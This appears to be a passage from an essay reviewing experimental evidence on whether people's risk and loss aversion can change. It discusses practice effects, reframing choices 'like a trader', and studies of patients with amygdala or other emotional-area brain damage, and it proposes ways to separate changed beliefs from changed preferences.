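Over longer periods, people's risk aversion changes more relative to other people's. Everyone can also become more or less risk-averse together. In Albania in 2019, researchers offered people a risky investment that depended on a coin toss. Participants invested an average of 41.7% of their money before two earthquakes, 33.6% between them and 23.4% after both. The odds of a coin toss were obvious, so changed beliefs about the bet are unlikely to explain the drop. But the researchers tested different people each time, so they didn't observe anyone's attitude changing.

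Bagaïni and colleagues also found that different measures of risk attitude agree poorly with each other. Pedroni (2017) suggests that people may construct their risk preferences when someone measures them, and do so differently for each task. If so, a person who seems to have changed her preference may never have had a settled one.

Repeating a test doesn't always make people bolder. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, 47 people with depression and 28 without it completed a gambling task on four separate visits. The correlations between visits averaged about 0.55, and neither group's average attitude to risk changed detectably.

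### Practice with the dice

An experiment in Santa Barbara in 2022 tested whether practice makes people less risk-averse. Each of 99 participants chose one of six gambles, and a roll of two dice decided which of two equally likely amounts it paid. The safest paid 28 points either way and the riskiest paid 2 or 66, with each point worth 15 cents. The fifth gamble had the highest average payoff, 36 points. Participants then made 24 practice rolls, wrote down what each would have paid, and chose again. The experimenters paid them for either the first choice or the last, but not for the practice.

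Afterwards, 36 people chose a riskier gamble than before, 18 chose a safer one and 45 didn't change. If those who switched had been equally likely to go either way, at least 36 of them would have chosen more risk only about 1% of the time. But the average choice moved only from 3.72 to 3.96 on the scale from one to six. Men accounted for much of the shift: 16 of the 20 men who switched chose more risk, compared with 20 of the 34 women.

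All the participants knew the odds, but some misunderstood the payoffs. In a later survey, 23 of 74 people failed to identify the gamble with the highest average payoff. Among those who switched, 20 said they had learned something about the task or about their own preferences, and 18 of these chose more risk. Learning which gamble pays most on average corrects a belief, but people who say they learned what they like may have discovered a preference or formed a new one, and their explanations don't show which.

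There was also no comparison group that chose twice without practising. And because the practice rolls were unpaid, nobody got used to losing real money, as people would in the exposure therapy the first commenter had in mind.

Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, repeated the procedure with 97 economics students in Bari. Each student did two of four tasks. On the original six gambles, with 47 usable pairs of choices, the researchers found no systematic change. A version with five gambles showed a shift towards risk that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two longer tasks, in which students made a list of choices, showed no overall change, but students who misrecorded their practice results tended to become more cautious.

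The Bari experiment had half as many participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Santa Barbara. Still, it leaves little reason to expect that 24 practice rolls will make a particular person noticeably bolder. More experience may have a larger effect. Ert and Haruvy found in 2017 that people moved closer to risk neutrality over 200 repetitions of a task with feedback. In an earlier study by Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, people who sampled an investment's possible returns in a simulation came to understand the investment better and chose riskier products with higher average returns. At least some of their initial caution therefore probably came from misunderstanding.

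### Thinking like a trader

*Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion* (Sokol-Hessner et al., 2009) tested a more deliberate method. Participants made choices about gambles in which they could win or lose money. For some choices they considered each gamble by itself, and for others they imagined that they were traders and that each gamble was one of many. The researchers estimated loss aversion by fitting an economic model to the choices, and measured bodily arousal by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

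When participants thought like traders, they became less loss-averse, and their bodies reacted less strongly to losses relative to gains. *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* (Canessa and Motterlini, 2013) reports that, in a follow-up experiment, regulating emotion also reduced the response to losses in the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps process threats.

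It is tempting to conclude that these people came to give losses less weight. But thinking of a gamble as one of many can change a person's choices even if she gives losses exactly the same weight. Take Samuelson's bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. A woman who minds losing a dollar two and a half times as much as she enjoys winning one values it at

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

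so she refuses. If she considers two such bets together and cares only about the total, she has one chance in four of winning $400, two in four of winning $100, and one in four of losing $200. The pair is worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = 25

to her, so she accepts. A researcher who modelled each bet separately would conclude that she now minded losses at most twice as much as gains. In fact she has only changed what she counts as a loss.

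To distinguish these explanations, experimenters could tell participants that a bet was the only one they would face. Someone who had been thinking about totals would have no other bets to include, so she should go back to refusing it. If she still accepted, she would be giving less weight to losses than before.

The reduced arousal suggests that losses did affect participants less, though arousal isn't the same as fear. *Do Emotions Benefit Investment Decisions?* measured skin conductance while non-professional investors made decisions. Their arousal before a choice didn't depend on how much they had just won or lost, and the paper's tentative interpretation is that it was a response to uncertainty. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, emotional pictures unrelated to the gambles altered loss aversion in people with little anxiety.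 So an emotion may affect how much weight a person gives to a loss, which makes the emotion and the weighting hard to separate.

Participants could switch between the two ways of thinking when the experimenters asked them to. This looks more like a technique for managing a reaction than a lasting change of preference. Years of practice may do more, but Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that professional traders are loss-averse too, and that experience reduces loss aversion without eliminating it. People who don't mind losses may be more likely to become traders, so we can't tell how much the job changed them by comparing them with everyone else.

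### Patients who react less to losses

Brain damage can have larger effects than instructions. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 15 patients with damage to areas that process emotion, 19 healthy people, and 7 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Each participant started with $20 and decided 20 times whether to invest a dollar on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails returned $2.50, so each investment returned $1.25 on average. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20.

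| | Patients with damage to emotional areas | Healthy people | Patients with other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested, all rounds | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average money at the end | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The difference in earnings overstates the advantage of investing more often, because part of it was luck. Given the odds and how often they invested, the three groups would on average have finished with about $24.19, $22.88 and $23.04.

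Ruth's square-root curve can't explain the healthy people's caution. Even if she had nothing but the $20, she would keep investing until she had almost nothing left. Omar's attitude explains their caution better. He values investing in a single round at −$1 + ¼ × $2.50, or about −38 cents, but he values investing in all 20 rounds at about $1.87 more than keeping the $20. Once fewer than eight rounds remained, he would no longer want to invest in the rest, and the healthy people also became more cautious as the task went on.

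But Omar wouldn't care whether he had won or lost the previous round, since his formula treats past winnings as a fixed sum. The healthy people invested much less often after losing. Shiv and colleagues think the healthy people were reacting emotionally to the loss, and the patients' steadiness supports this. Some healthy participants may also have believed that heads was more likely to follow heads. The experimenters could have tested for this by asking participants to estimate the odds before each toss.

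De Martino and colleagues (2010), in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, come closer to isolating the weight people give to losses. They tested two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Both had far less loss aversion than similar people without the damage, but they responded normally to changes in how much a gamble paid on average and how risky it was. They could evidently still assess gambles, but lacked the usual extra reluctance when they stood to lose money.

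Later results complicate this account. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) studied two patients with the same kind of damage. Both gambled more than other people, but their choices still depended on whether the experimenters described the same options as gains or losses. In a 2019 experiment, *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior*, hippocampal damage affected people's willingness to approach a reward when they risked a loss, but amygdala damage didn't.

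These experiments all compare patients with other people. Nobody measured the patients' attitudes to risk before the damage, and Talmi and colleagues' patients, whose condition was congenital, may never have had a different attitude. The experiments show that people can lack much of the usual caution about losses and still understand gambles, but not what it is like to lose that caution as an adult or how someone might do so safely.

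### What less caution costs

The investment task was designed to reward risk-taking. If tails had paid $1.50 instead of $2.50, each dollar invested would have returned 75 cents on average. A person who invested in 83.7% of the rounds would then have lost about $4.20 on average, compared with $2.90 for someone who invested in 57.6%.

All the patients with damage to emotional areas had done badly on the card game in which the decks with the biggest wins lose money overall. Players of that game have to discover the odds themselves, whereas everyone in the investment task knew them. Shiv and colleagues suggest that emotion might help when people have to discover the odds and get in the way when they already know them, but they leave the question open. The founder's decision is more like the card game, because no one can tell her the odds that her company will succeed. She might need her unease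 to notice that her customers are gradually leaving.

In the experiment reported in *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, players collected tokens while a virtual predator slept nearby. Two patients with amygdala damage spent less time in the safe part of the screen and picked up more tokens than other players. But they put themselves in more danger without keeping detectably more tokens by the end.

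Outside the laboratory, the consequences can be much worse. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that people with damage to the emotional parts of the brain typically lose their jobs and friends. In Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?*, Loewenstein says that the stock market compensates people for taking risks but that risk-taking elsewhere can be "disastrous". Patients with this damage have lost much more than a fear of losing money, so their difficulties don't show what would happen to someone who lost only that fear.

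*Reduced loss aversion in pathological gambling and alcohol dependence* (Genauck, Quester and colleagues, 2017) compared 19 pathological gamblers and 15 people dependent on alcohol with 17 healthy people, and found less loss aversion in the first two groups. Low loss aversion might have made these people more vulnerable to addiction, or addiction might have made them less sensitive to losses. Either possibility should worry someone who wants to stop minding losses altogether, but is only a weak objection to the founder's more limited wish to keep fear from stopping her when she has already checked a decision.

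### Which changes are changes of preference?

Suppose that a woman takes more risks after a training course. Several different things might have changed, and each would leave different signs:

| What changed | What researchers should see | Has her preference changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs about the odds or payoffs | She was already this bold when a chart showed her both | No |
| How much each extra pound matters to her | She is bolder even when she can't lose money, but mainly when the stakes are large for her | Yes |
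| The weight she gives to worse outcomes | She is bolder even when she can't lose money, and for small stakes too | Yes |
| The weight she gives to losses | She is bolder only when she could end up with less than she has now | Yes, if the old weight was part of her considered ranking |
| Her fear | Her judgment of which option is better stays the same, but she now acts on it | No, unless she counted the fear as a reason |

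The weight people give to losses is the hardest to classify. If losses stop ruining a woman's afternoons, she will rank gambles differently, but she may still care as much as before about having a pleasant afternoon. A woman who thinks her flinch from losses is silly can learn to ignore it without changing her considered ranking of gambles.

The Santa Barbara experiment can't separate most of these changes. None of its gambles could leave participants with less money than they brought, though some people may have seen a low payoff as a loss. The trader experiment measured loss aversion and arousal separately, but it needs the extra test with a single bet. The investment task can't distinguish a smaller weight on losses from less fear or a different belief about the next toss.

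To find out whether anyone has the founder's problem, researchers would have to ask participants which option they judge better, separately from which one they choose. A treatment that brought their choices closer to their original judgments would have removed an obstacle, while one that moved their judgments towards risk without changing their beliefs or feelings would have changed a preference. Researchers would also need to include a comparison group and test participants again months later, because a single set of choices between gambles is an unreliable measure.

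Researchers should also ask whether people are glad they changed. The Santa Barbara experimenters came closest when they asked participants why they had changed or kept their choices, but people can explain a change without welcoming it. Shiv and colleagues reported how often people invested and how much they earned. NYU's *Thinking Like A Trader* (2019), which summarises the trader experiments, reports changes in choices, emotional responses and brain activity, but not whether participants wanted to keep thinking that way.

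Researchers could ask participants before treatment, not only afterwards, which parts of their caution they want to lose and which they want to keep. The treatment itself might make people approve of it, as the pill that made the founder love her job would. Someone might want to stop lying awake over her savings but still want to feel uneasy when a stranger offers her a guaranteed return. If she later slept well and sent the stranger her savings, she might be content, at least for a while, but the treatment would have removed the unease she had asked to keep.
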